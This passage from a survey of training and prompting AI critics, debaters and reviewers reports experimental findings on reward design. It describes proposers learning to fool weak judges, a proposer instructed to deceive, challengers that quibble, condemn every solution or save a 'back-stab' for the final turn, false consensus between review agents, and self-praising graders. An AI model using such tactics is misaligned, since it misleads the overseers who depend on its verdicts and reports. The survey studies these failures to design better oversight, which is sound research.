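Other adjustments did worse. Preliminary runs that allowed a draw were no better than training with the judge alone. The researchers also tried two ways to help the judge without a challenger. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the proposer learned to fool it even faster than before. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply when the proposer had to write in short numbered steps.

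### When the reward contradicts the instructions

The default prompt in this experiment told the challenger that its primary duty was to the truth, that it should confirm a solution if it was right, and that misleading the judge would be a failure. Early in training, the challenger often confirmed right solutions. By the end it rarely did, and its critiques looked the same as those of a challenger prompted to give the strongest possible evidence against every solution. Both versions learned to attack skipped steps and to quibble about wording, for example by asking whether a problem's numbers had to be real.

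The constant-sum reward explains the change. A challenger that confirms a correct solution earns 0 when all eight votes go to the proposer, but it earns 0.125 if it raises a quibble that wins one vote.

Kenton and colleagues found that the same pressure can override a dishonest instruction. In another set of runs, they told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake from the judge. At first it complied, though it sometimes mentioned the instruction in its visible solution. Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, with peak accuracy similar to that of a normally prompted proposer. Solving a problem was apparently an easier way to win votes than defending a wrong answer. This is a fairly mild test, because a deceptive habit that the model has learned may be harder to train away than one that comes from a prompt.

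So the reward led a proposer to give right answers even though it was told to deceive, and led a challenger to attack those answers even though it was told to be honest. This happened because a right answer is the proposer's best defense against criticism, while the challenger benefits from the truth only when the solution is wrong. When the solution is right, the challenger has to rely on the judge making a mistake.

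Rewarding the challenger for following the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, only partly helped. In the runs with an answer key described earlier, the challenger learned to classify solutions well but was slow to learn to convince the weaker judge of the right verdict. This task also requires more than ordinary debate, since the challenger must persuade the judge to accept right answers as well as reject wrong ones.

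The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, whatever the quality of the reasoning, and this rule may add to the difficulty. Exposing a bad step does not settle whether the answer is right, because flawed reasoning can still lead to the right number. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which a weak judge cannot do reliably. The original case for debate rested on the assumption that refuting one point would be enough.

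### More accurate answers, less accurate verdicts

Kenton and colleagues discuss a smaller, concurrent experiment by another team. It used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both proposer and challenger, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge, and competition problems from the MATH dataset. In one version, the challenger wrote a single critique. In another, the proposer replied to the critique and the challenger wrote the final response.

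The proposer's answers to new problems became more accurate during training. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than training an unopposed proposer, but worse than training with an answer key. The judge's verdicts, however, got worse. In the longer version, they became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. When the Qwen model served as its own judge, the same trend appeared more gradually, and debate had no clear advantage over training an unopposed proposer.

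The challenger had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms, typically as incomplete or inadequate, whether or not it had found an error. In the longer version, it developed a trick the researchers called a back-stab. It agreed with the proposer in its first critique, then declared the solution incorrect in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

It may seem odd that a proposer can learn from a judge that is getting worse. The reason is that training depends on the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers, and much less on how high those rewards are. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the proposer's answers are right throughout:

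| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 50% | 5% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 82% | 43% |
| Average advantage of a right answer | 0.40 | 0.25 |

By the end of training, the judge is wrong more often than not, but a right answer still earns 0.25 more than a wrong one. The team's algorithm compared eight attempts at the same problem and subtracted their average reward from each, so harsh criticism that lowers all eight rewards equally has no effect on training. If six of the eight attempts are right, the average reward late in training is about 0.24. A right answer then scores about 0.06 above the average and a wrong one about 0.19 below it, so training still favours right answers.

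A proposer can withstand only so much of this. As the gap narrows, chance variation in the votes makes it harder to detect, and if the judge rejects everything, the gap disappears. That is probably what happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit. Even when a poor judge still trains a good proposer, people can't rely on the judge's verdicts.

The two teams' judges may have fared differently for several reasons. The smaller experiment capped each turn at 768 tokens, very roughly 550 words, while Kenton and colleagues allowed only 150 words. Kenton and colleagues point instead to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think the other team limited the length of the model's reasoning for this reason. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore reflect a model learning to work within a tight limit. The smaller experiment's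 main results also came from one random seed, and that team put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the unopposed proposer.

They proposed two repairs but had not yet tested either. One is a large penalty for the challenger whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This would discourage false alarms, but somebody has to decide which critiques are spurious. If the same weak judge decides, the proposer will have a reason to call even sound critiques spurious.

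The other fix is to have both agents write their final statements at the same time, so that neither can save an attack until the other cannot answer. This should make a back-stab less useful, but the challenger could still put a false claim in its final statement. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters with simultaneous speeches, and the judge's accuracy rose, but their debaters also had equivalent roles, so the timing may not have caused the improvement. The researchers who ran the smaller experiment were unsure whether such changes would produce a robust game or whether each would just lead to a subtler trick.

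### Whether the challenger needs training

If a trained challenger tends to hack the judge, a developer might prefer to train only the proposer. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a version of this idea that takes less compute and doesn't change any model's weights. The researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. Raising N imitates the pressure of training, and they could raise it separately for each agent.

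For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each exchange by answering "yes" or "no", and the probability it gave to "yes" was the proposer's score. The main experiment covered 28 questions in programming, visual logic puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved in some of its attempts, but no more than 60%.

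Selecting solutions on the judge's opinion alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles, but lowered it on the programming questions even as the judge's approval rose. Adding a challenger counteracted this judge hacking on the programming and Lean questions, and generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but did harm in Lean. Giving the proposer as many extra words of reasoning as the debate used worked less well than debate on programming and puzzles, but better in Lean.

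Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of an ordinary one, made no measurable difference overall, but the effect varied by question. On five of the ten programming questions, the stronger critiques helped because they were better at finding an input on which the program failed. On another question, even the strongest critiques could not find such an input, and choosing them made the result worse.

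One of these programs was supposed to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula, N × M × (N × M + N − 1), that fitted the only sample it had checked. A weaker critique tried several small cases, wrongly concluded that the formula fitted them all, and left the judge 59% in favour of the program. A stronger one tried two arms of length 1, where the formula gives 6, and said the true answer was 4. The judge's support fell to zero. The formula does fail on that input, but the true answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the end of the first arm and then four more on average to reach the end of the other. A judge limited to one word had little chance of noticing the winning critique's mistake.

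Arcadia's results suggest that an untrained challenger may be enough. But Kenton and colleagues consider it essential to train the challenger along with the proposer, because their preliminary runs with a frozen model as the challenger did no better than training with the judge alone, and some did worse. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

The most likely explanation is the amount of pressure on the proposer. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions can only select from what the model already tends to write. Reinforcement learning can build up a new habit over many steps, including a way of writing that a frozen challenger never learns to attack, as happened in *RLAC* when the challenger was no longer trained. Best-of-N selection also treats each question separately, so it cannot discover a trick on one problem and reuse it on the next. Kenton and colleagues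 suspect that such tricks spread easily, because a proposer may be able to exploit the same weakness in a judge on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges both limits and suggests that training the challenger may start to help only once the proposer has learned to exploit an untrained one.

The number of critiques also differed. Arcadia's "ordinary" challenger was in effect an average over many critiques of the same solution, whereas each sampled solution in Kenton and colleagues' training faced only one. A follow-up analysis of Arcadia's data found that averaging the judge's score over many critiques had a large effect, while picking the harshest critique had a minimal effect except on programming questions with rebuttals. A frozen challenger might therefore do better in training if the proposer's reward were averaged over several critiques,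 though this would take more computation.

The untrained challengers may not have been equally useful either. Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic helped only when it classified answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims. Sonnet was much stronger than Arcadia's judge, and it was prompted never to concede. Kenton and colleagues' challenger often conceded before training, and their judge initially solved the problems about as well as the model it assessed. They do not identify the frozen critics or give figures for those runs, so this explanation is a guess.

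Arcadia's result also doesn't show that training the challenger is useless. The experiment used only 28 questions, and its estimates become noisier as selection gets stricter, so it could have missed a small benefit. A direct test would train the same proposer for the same length of time against either a frozen challenger or a learning one. Some runs would use one critique per solution, and others would use the average of several.

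## Training editors and helpful critics on the revised answer

A challenger trained against a proposer gets no reward when the answer is right unless it can make the answer look wrong. An editor doesn't have this incentive, because its reward depends on how good the revised answer is and falls if its advice spoils a right answer.

In most of these experiments, the editor only gives advice and the proposer does the rewriting. Papers call this adviser a critic. If Q measures the quality of an answer, the simplest reward is

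R = Q(revised answer).

Suppose the draft is the function that returns `year % 4 == 0`, and Q is 1 if a function gives the right result for every year from 1600 to 2400 and 0 otherwise. If the critic writes "exclude century years unless they are divisible by 400", the proposer can produce the right function, and the critic earns 1. If the critic writes "exclude century years", the revision fails for 2000 and the critic earns 0, even though it noticed a real fault. "No changes needed" also earns 0 here, but would earn 1 if the draft were already right. Under the opposed rewards in *RLAC*, a challenger would earn its point as soon as the draft failed for 1900, whether or not a later revision was right.

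If the proposer also trains on Q, the two agents share a reward. Freezing the proposer and training only the critic is simpler.

### A critic for a fixed programmer

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic for programming this way, using a method called CTRL. The proposer and the critic both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, and the researchers trained only the critic. It first learned to imitate critiques that Qwen2.5-Coder had written with access to test results. Then, in reinforcement learning, the critic wrote several critiques of the same program, the proposer revised the program once for each, and a critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test. After training, the critic worked without seeing test results.

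The table shows the effect of one revision on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The percentages are shares of all the problems.

| Source of the critique | Programs that pass | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 7.9% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Critic after imitation only | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
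| Critic after full CTRL training | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

Only 7.9% of the first drafts were right, so the last column understates how often revision spoiled a right program. The untrained critic led the proposer to spoil nearly a quarter of its right programs, and the fully trained critic about one in nine. Five rounds of critique and revision raised the pass rate to 16.2% without increasing the share of right programs spoiled.

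The critic also helped a stronger proposer, GPT-4o, whose pass rate on CodeContests rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o did better with advice from the untrained critic (35.4%) than from the trained one (33.4%).

Reinforcement learning made the critic's advice more useful but barely improved its ability to tell right programs from wrong ones. Its macro-F1 on that task had already risen from 61.2 to 68.6 in the imitation stage, when it copied critiques based on real test results. Reinforcement learning on the revised programs added only another half a point.

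### Verdicts and improvement

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, looked into why this happens. They trained critics for a fixed proposer on school mathematics problems, using three rewards based on the revised answer:

| Draft and revision | Final correctness | Change in correctness | Correction bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
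| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any given draft, the first two rewards both give exactly one point more for a right revision than for a wrong one. Both made the critic too cautious, so it spoiled fewer right answers but repaired few wrong ones. The correction bonus made it too aggressive, so it repaired more answers but also put more right ones at risk. Under every reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

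A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the critic can't tell whether a draft is right, and its advice to change an answer is as likely to fix a wrong one as to spoil a right one. Let p be the probability that the draft is wrong. Under the first two rewards, advising a change raises the critic's expected reward only if p is above 1/2. Under the correction bonus, it does so if p > 0.2 × (1 − p), which means p above 1/6. The proposer got about a third of these problems wrong, so a critic that couldn't tell right drafts from wrong ones would do best to advise no changes under the first two rewards and to advise changing every answer under the correction bonus.

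Xi and colleagues' solution has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 for a correct verdict on the draft and 0 for a wrong one. In the second, it earns

R = (1 if the revised answer is right) + β × (1 if the verdict on the draft is right),

where β sets the weight of the verdict. A further penalty keeps the critic close to what it learned in the first stage.

With Qwen2.5-7B as both proposer and critic, revised answers were on average 9.02 percentage points more accurate than the proposer's answers without a critic on three sets of problems like those used in training, and 5.70 points more accurate on two unfamiliar sets. But a critic trained in the style of CTRL raised accuracy by 5.1 and 3.3 points on the same sets, so the two-stage method added only 3.9 and 2.5 points over that critic.

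The closest available comparison between rewarding correct verdicts and rewarding improvement comes from tests that removed parts of the method. These tests used a 3-billion-parameter model and two problem sets, MATH and AQuA.

| Critic's reward | MATH: revised answers right | MATH: verdicts right | AQuA: revised answers right | AQuA: verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 44.2% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
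| Revised answer (CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.5% | 62.2% |
| Verdict | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Verdict, then revised answer | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Both from the start | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Verdict, then both (full method) | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |

Rewarding a critic only for its verdicts produced revised answers about as accurate as rewarding the revised answers did. On AQuA, the difference was three questions. But the critic rewarded for verdicts was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so that reward looks like the better choice if a developer can use only one.

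Combining the rewards worked best, because the proposer needs useful advice as well as a correct verdict. In one of the paper's examples, a critic that had finished only the first stage spotted an error but gave poor advice, and the revision was still wrong. The second stage also needs the verdict reward. Without that reward and the penalty for drifting, the critic's verdicts on AQuA became no better than they had been before reinforcement learning.

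The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. CTRL used a slightly different training algorithm, and the full method had more training than the one-stage versions because it trained for two stages of 500 steps.

Other researchers have combined the two kinds of reward. *RefCritic* (2025) does so for mathematics. *ProCrit* (2026) trains models to detect sarcasm in posts that combine images and text. It rewards a critic for scoring right answers high and wrong ones low, and adds a bonus when the critic's feedback leads to a verified improvement. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), on generating web pages, keeps a reward for correct diagnosis throughout, so that a critic can't make up for a wrong diagnosis with a lucky revision.

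### Training both agents

A frozen proposer may not know how to use good advice. Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *ACC-Collab*, trained a proposer and a critic to maximize the accuracy of the proposer's final answer after five rounds of discussion. The value of any message along the way is

r = P(final answer is right, given the conversation so far),

which they estimated by simulating another round several times. To find useful messages, they told an agent the right answer, or a wrong one, and had it write a message that steered the conversation that way. If this raised or lowered the estimated accuracy by enough, the agent trained to prefer the better of the steered and ordinary messages. The critic trained first, and the proposer then learned to work with it.

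The table gives average accuracy over five sets of questions. The untrained group is a discussion among copies of the original model.

| Base model | Untrained group | Only critic trained | Only proposer trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8B) | 75.1% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| Mistral (7B) | 70.0% | 74.1% | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemma-2 (2B) | 70.6% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 72.7% |

Training the proposer alone brought most of the benefit, and training the critic as well added at most slightly more than a point. Training only the critic worked about as well as training only the proposer for Mistral, but gave about half the improvement for the other two models. Some of the improvement did not come from discussion, because in some cases the trained proposer's first answers, written before the critic's first comment, were also more accurate.

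Untrained critics often went along with wrong answers, while critics trained with the shared reward disagreed more often and gave more detailed reasons. The reward should have this effect, since agreeing with a wrong answer earns neither agent anything. This is an important difference from the agreement rewards that led models to give the same answer to everything.

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that all have the same role. Each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own, and a vote decides the final answer. A separate model scores each answer by estimating the probability that it is right. An agent's reward for an answer combines that answer's score with the average score of everyone's answers in later rounds. Suppose all rounds count equally, an agent's first answer scores 0.2, and the group's answers average 0.9 in each of two later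 rounds. The agent earns (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.67, for its first answer. An agent can therefore benefit from offering a wrong answer that contains a useful idea.

The researchers trained a small model, Phi-3, on questions about whether one statement follows from another, then tested three copies of it on school mathematics. The copies' accuracy rose from 67.7% in the first round to 72.0% in the third, while the accuracy of untrained copies fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. Models trained on mathematics were no better than the original when they answered alone, so they had apparently learned to make better use of the discussion. Training models to imitate successful discussions instead made the group less accurate. Extra rewards for correcting oneself or influencing others helped only modestly.

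### Critics for writing

An essay has no answer key, so another model usually has to judge whether a revision is better. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) found that larger critics wrote critiques that the judge scored higher, but on average the same proposer improved barely more with them than with critiques from smaller critics. Given the same critique, larger proposers followed it better and improved more.

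They therefore designed a reward called TAIScore. The judge reads the instruction, draft, critique and revision. It checks whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the proposer follows the advice, whether that aspect of the text improves, and whether the result still fits the instruction. It gives the critic a score from 1 to 10.

Kim and colleagues compared this with rewarding only the quality of the critique and with rewarding only a better revision. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, was both proposer and critic. The table shows how much one revision raised its average score on the benchmark WritingBench, which started at 72.3.

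| Feedback on the draft | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| TAIScore critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| Untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | 1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for the quality of the critique | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for a better revision | 2.11 |
| Critic trained with TAIScore | 2.78 |

The pattern resembles Xi and colleagues' results, though the task is very different. Rewarding good critiques and rewarding good revisions led to similar gains, and a reward based on both did better.

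The researchers also trained the proposer to prefer revisions that improved on its drafts. The proposer's score rose to 75.6 with the critic rewarded for better revisions and to 76.0, only slightly higher, with the TAIScore critic. Alternately training the critic and the proposer for three rounds raised the score to 76.7. A critic trained for this proposer also helped it more than critics trained for smaller models.

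### Assigning credit

A critic that shares the reward for the revised answer gets credit for improvements the proposer would have made anyway. In Kim and colleagues' table, the proposer gained almost a point when it revised without any feedback, nearly half as much as it gained with a critic rewarded for better revisions. Revising without feedback doesn't always help, however. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about one point when it revised its own answers. A sound critique can also go unrewarded because the proposer ignores it or makes a new mistake.

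Comparing several critiques of the same draft, as CTRL does, cancels out improvements that would have happened anyway. A single revision may still go well or badly by chance. *Learning the Loop* reduces the effect of chance by having the proposer revise several times from each critique.

Another approach is to subtract what the proposers could do alone. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains a critic that gives its own final answer, and the part of its reward that depends on accuracy is

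2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0) − 2 × (proposers' average accuracy on that question).

A right answer from the critic is worth only 0.2 if the proposers are right 90% of the time, but 1.8 if they are right 10% of the time. *TRACER* (2026) avoids the problem by replacing the shared reward with separate ones. Its proposer is rewarded only for a correct answer, and its reviewer only for a correct verdict.

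There is also evidence that teams can learn without individual credit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on the same team reward, and cites earlier work in which this approach matched more elaborate methods on tasks from the video game StarCraft. But a rising team reward doesn't show that every agent contributes. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) found that in cooperative games one agent sometimes learned to do the whole task while its partner stood idle. A developer who wants a useful critic therefore has to test what happens without it. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) let the proposer try again without a critic, using the same amount of computation. Attempts guided by the critic improved more, and the critic's advantage was largest late in training.

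### Solving the task again

An editor can improve an answer without finding its errors, by discarding the draft and solving the problem itself. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, tested this with untrained models by giving a reviewer a real draft, an empty draft in the same format, or only the question.

On 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 33.3% of the time. Gemini Flash, a stronger model, reached 87.4% when it revised those answers and 89.9% when it never saw them, so its high score after revising is not evidence of effective editing. On programming problems, the reviewer did worse with a weak model's program than with an empty code template. Drafts were most useful when a strong model wrote them and a weaker one revised them.

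A reward for the final answer does not discourage the editor from solving the task again instead of correcting the draft. This is fine if the user wants only a right answer, though sending the question straight to the stronger model may use less compute. It matters more if somebody needs a record of the error, or if the editor's corrections are supposed to show which drafts were wrong.

Keeping the critic from rewriting the answer helps, but the critic can still put a full solution in its advice. Its advice can also lead to a right answer even when the critic misjudges the draft. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o review 600 critiques that had turned wrong answers into right ones, and about 4% contained an incorrect verdict. Still, most had identified the draft as wrong, and Kim and colleagues found that mismatched critiques led to worse results than no critique. The content of the advice seems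 to have mattered in both studies.

### When both agents please the same scorer

A challenger with opposed rewards gains by exposing a trick that fools the judge, but neither agent gains by doing so when the critic and proposer share a reward. If a judge overrates confident prose, the critic can recommend a more confident tone, the proposer can adopt it, and both earn more reward. Tests and answer keys make this harder but not impossible. If the tests for the leap-year function cover only 2020 to 2025, the faulty version passes, and the critic earns full marks for saying that it needs no changes.

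Park and colleagues trained their verifier and their agents on different questions to keep the agents from overfitting to the verifier. The verifier could still have a weakness that affects it on every question. Kim and colleagues had a model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore critiques for 200 prompts. It chose the same best critique as the original judge for 89.5% of the prompts. In a blind comparison on 50 writing prompts, people preferred the trained proposer's text 42 times and the original model's 3 times, with 5 ties.

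These checks make it unlikely that the improvement existed only in the judge's scores, but two models can be biased toward the same kind of prose. The human comparison also left out the critics rewarded only for revisions, which would be the most likely to encourage superficial changes. Kenton and colleagues found that an opponent delayed judge hacking in mathematics, but no one has tested whether a cooperative critic would delay it or speed it up.

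### Rivalry and cooperation at equal cost

No published experiment appears to have trained a pure challenger and an editor from the same model at equal cost. The nearest is Beliaev (2026), in *Agon*, which compares a cooperative and a competitive reward for an agent that reads a draft and then solves the problem itself. Two versions of the same base model take turns drafting and responding. The responding agent sees a summary of the draft's reasoning without the final answer. Its main rewards are

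cooperative: 2 for a right answer

competitive: 2 for a right answer, plus 1 if the draft was wrong.

The competitive and cooperative pairs generated the same amount of text. On hard mathematics problems, the competitive pair was right 61% of the time, the cooperative pair 46%, and a single model trained to revise its own drafts 32%.

The 15-point gap is weaker evidence for rivalry than it appears, because the competitive reward isn't constant-sum. The drafting agent loses nothing when the responding agent beats it, and the responding agent gains nothing from making a correct draft look wrong. The extra point resembles Xi and colleagues' correction bonus, because it makes correcting a wrong draft worth more than repeating a correct one. The advantage may therefore come from concentrating training on problems where drafts fail rather than from rivalry. Both agents also rewrite the answer,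 so the result doesn't show how an agent that only raises objections would compare.

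## Prompting a challenger without training it

Many developers cannot retrain the models they use, so they create a challenger with instructions alone. This takes little work to set up, but the agent learns nothing from one task to the next. If it raises too many false alarms or approves everything, the developer has to notice the pattern and rewrite the prompt.

### Adversarial Review and false consensus

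Qiu and Gill built Adversarial Review by changing one design choice at a time and measuring the effect on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every role. In the final design, the critic and the reviewer must agree on a review before the main agent edits.

| Method | Agents | Problems solved | Hard problems solved (of 57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 77% | 35 |
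| Agent criticizes its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

Adding one or two reviewers made almost no difference. Adversarial Review, which also has a critic to check the reviewer, solved about ten more problems than the version with one reviewer. It also solved about five more than MARS, whose three reviewers never see each other's comments, but a gap that small could easily be chance. The critic may not explain all of the improvement, because Adversarial Review can repeat the whole cycle until a review finds nothing wrong, while the main agent revised its code only once in the versions with one or two reviewers.

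The same protocol did worst when the task was to write a good review. SWE-PRBench contains 100 real code changes from GitHub, and GPT-5.2 compares an agent's comments on each change with those of the human reviewers. Adversarial Review scored an F1 of 0.457, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer and about 0.50 for MARS and for two reviewers.

In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file, without citing any code, and the critic gave in. The final review omitted the bug, though MARS caught it. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, meaning that the agents agree on a conclusion the evidence does not support. It is especially misleading because someone who reads only the final review will take the agents' agreement as confirmation. The protocol encourages false consensus because the exchange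 continues until the agents agree or run out of rounds. Agents that all have the same role can conform in a similar way.

The remedy was a change to the prompts. The critic could originally only agree or disagree. In the new version, it has to say which kind of disagreement it has:

- If it can cite code that contradicts the reviewer's claim, the reviewer must revise or drop the claim.
- If it has only a doubt, the reviewer must find code that either confirms the bug or refutes it.

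Suppose a reviewer claims that the faulty leap-year function fails for 2000. The critic can cite `year % 4 == 0`, which correctly gives "true" for 2000, and the reviewer has to withdraw the claim. If the reviewer instead claims that the function fails for 1900 and the critic merely calls this speculative, the reviewer can cite the same line to show that the bug is real.

With these prompts, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest score of the five versions. But Qiu and Gill wrote the prompts after studying failures on this benchmark and tested them on the same 100 changes, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other code. Agents are also scored against the human comments, so an agent can lose points for finding a real bug that the humans missed.

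On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the original two-verdict version fixed 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for an agent working alone. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the lone agent. In one issue it fixed, a plotting library lost its axis-label settings whenever a user cleared a chart. The other two methods tried to restore the settings afterwards. The critic noticed that the reviewer had made the same mistake, and the main agent then fixed the step that erased the settings.

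The review loop also caused failures. One task was to add an option to a tool that writes tables. The reviewer raised the case of a user calling the reading function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The main agent added a new reading function, removed a setting that other code relied on, and failed the tests. An agent working alone made a smaller change that passed.

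### Points written into a prompt

Some developers try to reproduce a reward by writing a scoring system into the prompt. skills.sh's *Hunter / Skeptic / Referee* describes a code-review scheme that it credits to a developer called danpeguine. A hunter looks for bugs, a skeptic tries to disprove each report, and a referee decides who is right. LLMBase's *Hunter Skeptic Referee* gives the points:

| Agent | Gains | Losses |
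|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 1, 5 or 10 for a bug, depending on its severity | – |
| Skeptic | the bug's points for disproving a false alarm | twice the bug's points for dismissing a real bug |
| Referee | 1 for a correct judgment | 1 for an incorrect judgment |

On paper, the incentives fit together well. The hunter loses nothing for a false alarm, so it should report anything suspicious. The skeptic can lose twice what it can gain, so it should dismiss a report only when it is more than 2/3 sure that the report is false, whatever the bug's severity. A challenger that loses two points per false alarm and gains one per real error has the same threshold. If the skeptic is only 60% sure that a report is false, it should leave the report alone. A referee with the same estimate should reject the report, because it gains and loses equally and the report is more likely false than true.

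Losing these points does not change the skeptic's weights, so the points are not a training reward. SkillsMP's *Adversarial Bug Hunt*, a variant of the scheme, describes them as a prompting technique that works through sycophancy, the tendency of models to give users what they seem to want. It adds that nobody tracks the points. They can therefore affect the agents only as any other words in the prompt do.

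The best evidence on whether models follow such numbers comes from the simpler decision of whether to answer a question or abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating the scoring rule in the prompt, and that rule has the same structure as the skeptic's. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining earns 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

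In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% confident. The models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, still answered almost every question, even on a very hard test where they were often wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

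Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effects of the numbers in a prompt from those of the surrounding words. The main experiment covered 12 versions of small open models (3–8 billion parameters). Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The threshold still had very little effect when the prompt also stated how likely the model's answer was to be right.

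Larger models may respond more to the threshold or penalty. Moon cites earlier experiments in which frontier models abstained more often as either one rose, though not as much as the rule required.

Promises of payment seem to do even less. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros, and found that offering money had no detectable effect on accuracy. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compared a prompt praising caution with one praising confidence in a 20-billion-parameter model. The model hedged 13–17% of its answers with the cautious prompt and 4% with the confident one. Its accuracy was identical at a medium level of reasoning. At a high level, it got 19 of 24 problems right with the cautious prompt and 16 with the confident one, too small a difference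 to mean much.

None of these experiments involved reviewing code, but together they suggest that the wording of the skeptic's role matters more than setting its penalty at twice the bug's points. A developer could test this by raising the penalty to ten times those points and seeing whether the skeptic dismisses fewer reports.

Another option is to ask the skeptic for a probability and have the harness apply the 2/3 threshold. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence, GPT-5-mini's average score under high penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where always abstaining scores 0. This works only if the probabilities are reliable. Moon's external threshold of 75% was calibrated on one set of trivia questions, and on another set it did worse than always abstaining.

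The scheme also keeps the agents' contexts separate, so the skeptic does not see the hunter's enthusiasm. According to skills.sh, this makes each verdict "genuinely independent". Separation stops one agent from influencing another's judgment, but it can't remove errors that they share. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had three models judge the same faulty programs, and they wrongly accepted 45%, 60% and 26%. If their mistakes were independent, about 7% of the programs would have been accepted by all three, but 16% were.

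*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) addresses this weakness with a longer pipeline for finding software defects. Several hunters propose defects, and agents instructed to reject the proposals attack them in four stages. The proposals that survive are checked by a different model and tested empirically. The empirical test is the most valuable addition because it does not depend on any model's judgment.

### A separate evaluator

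An engineer at Anthropic used a similar division of labor in 2026 to build web pages and complete applications. One agent, the generator, did the work, and another, the evaluator, graded it. Agents that graded their own work tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make a generator critical of its own work, although separating the roles did not by itself eliminate the undue praise.

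The tuning still took several rounds. Early versions of the evaluator found real problems, then explained them away and approved the work. The engineer read the logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt. The final evaluator operated the application in a browser as a user would. Before each stage, it also agreed with the generator on the criteria for finished work, 27 of them in one case.

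In one comparison, a single agent built a program for making video games, but the games did not respond to the controls. The full system built a working program at more than 20 times the cost. It also included a planning agent, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the generator could do reliably, but it still caught missing features in harder ones.

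### Detecting errors and generating workflows

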